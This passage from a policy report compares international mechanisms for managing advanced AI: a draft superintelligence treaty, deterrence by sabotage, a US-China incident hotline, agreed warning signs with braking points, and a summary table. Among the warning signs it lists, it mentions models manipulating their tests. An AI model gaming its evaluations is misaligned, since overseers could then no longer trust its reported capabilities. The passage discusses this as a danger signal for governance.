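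The draft treaty would reduce this uncertainty because its members would agree in advance to presume that any unauthorised project exceeding the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. That would make a threat of sabotage clearer and perhaps more credible, though a government whose data centres had been sabotaged might break its promise not to retaliate.

### Hotlines and shared warning signs

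Some measures don't require anyone to slow down, such as the hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Neither government would have to reveal how its models work. The hotline helps only if both sides use it honestly, and a government might hesitate to report an accident that exposed a weakness or embarrassed a leading company. But it would often have reason to call, because the other side might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

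The two governments could also agree in advance on which developments are dangerous. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, lists possible warning signs, including AI doing much more AI research by itself, models manipulating their tests and unusual increases in computing. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, also proposes that both countries commit beforehand to slowing or pausing certain work if these signs appear. They would not need to trust each other if cheating were easy enough to detect and had consequences serious enough to deter it.

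Setting the trigger would be difficult because some of these signs, such as AI speeding up AI research, had arguably appeared by the time she wrote. The governments would have to start slowing down at once or set the trigger at a higher level of danger, and a country that was behind would have reason to prefer the lower trigger. Most of the evidence would also be inside companies, where satellites couldn't detect it. But the two governments could exchange warnings without promising to slow down, and doing so would help them learn how far they could rely on each other's reports.

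The proposals differ most in how they would cope if a major company or country stayed out.

| Mechanism | Who must join | How others would check | If one major party refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Ideally all frontier developers | Shared auditor, whistleblowers or a regulator | It can overtake those that pause, unless a law binds it |
| Legislators' pacing framework | All frontier laboratories | Independent third parties | The others can slow down only as far as their lead allows |
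| Draft superintelligence treaty | The United States and China, then nearly every country | Chip registers, inspections, interviews and intelligence | Without the United States or China it fails; others face chip embargoes, sanctions and possibly attack |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nobody, but rivals must be able to carry out the threat | Spying and satellites | Refusal makes no difference unless the state can hide or protect its project |
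| Incident hotline | At least two governments | Each compares reports with its own evidence | The others lose its warnings but can still talk among themselves |
| Shared warning signs with agreed braking points | The United States and China | Evaluators inside companies, plus intelligence on computing | The other can still watch for the signs but has less reason to brake |
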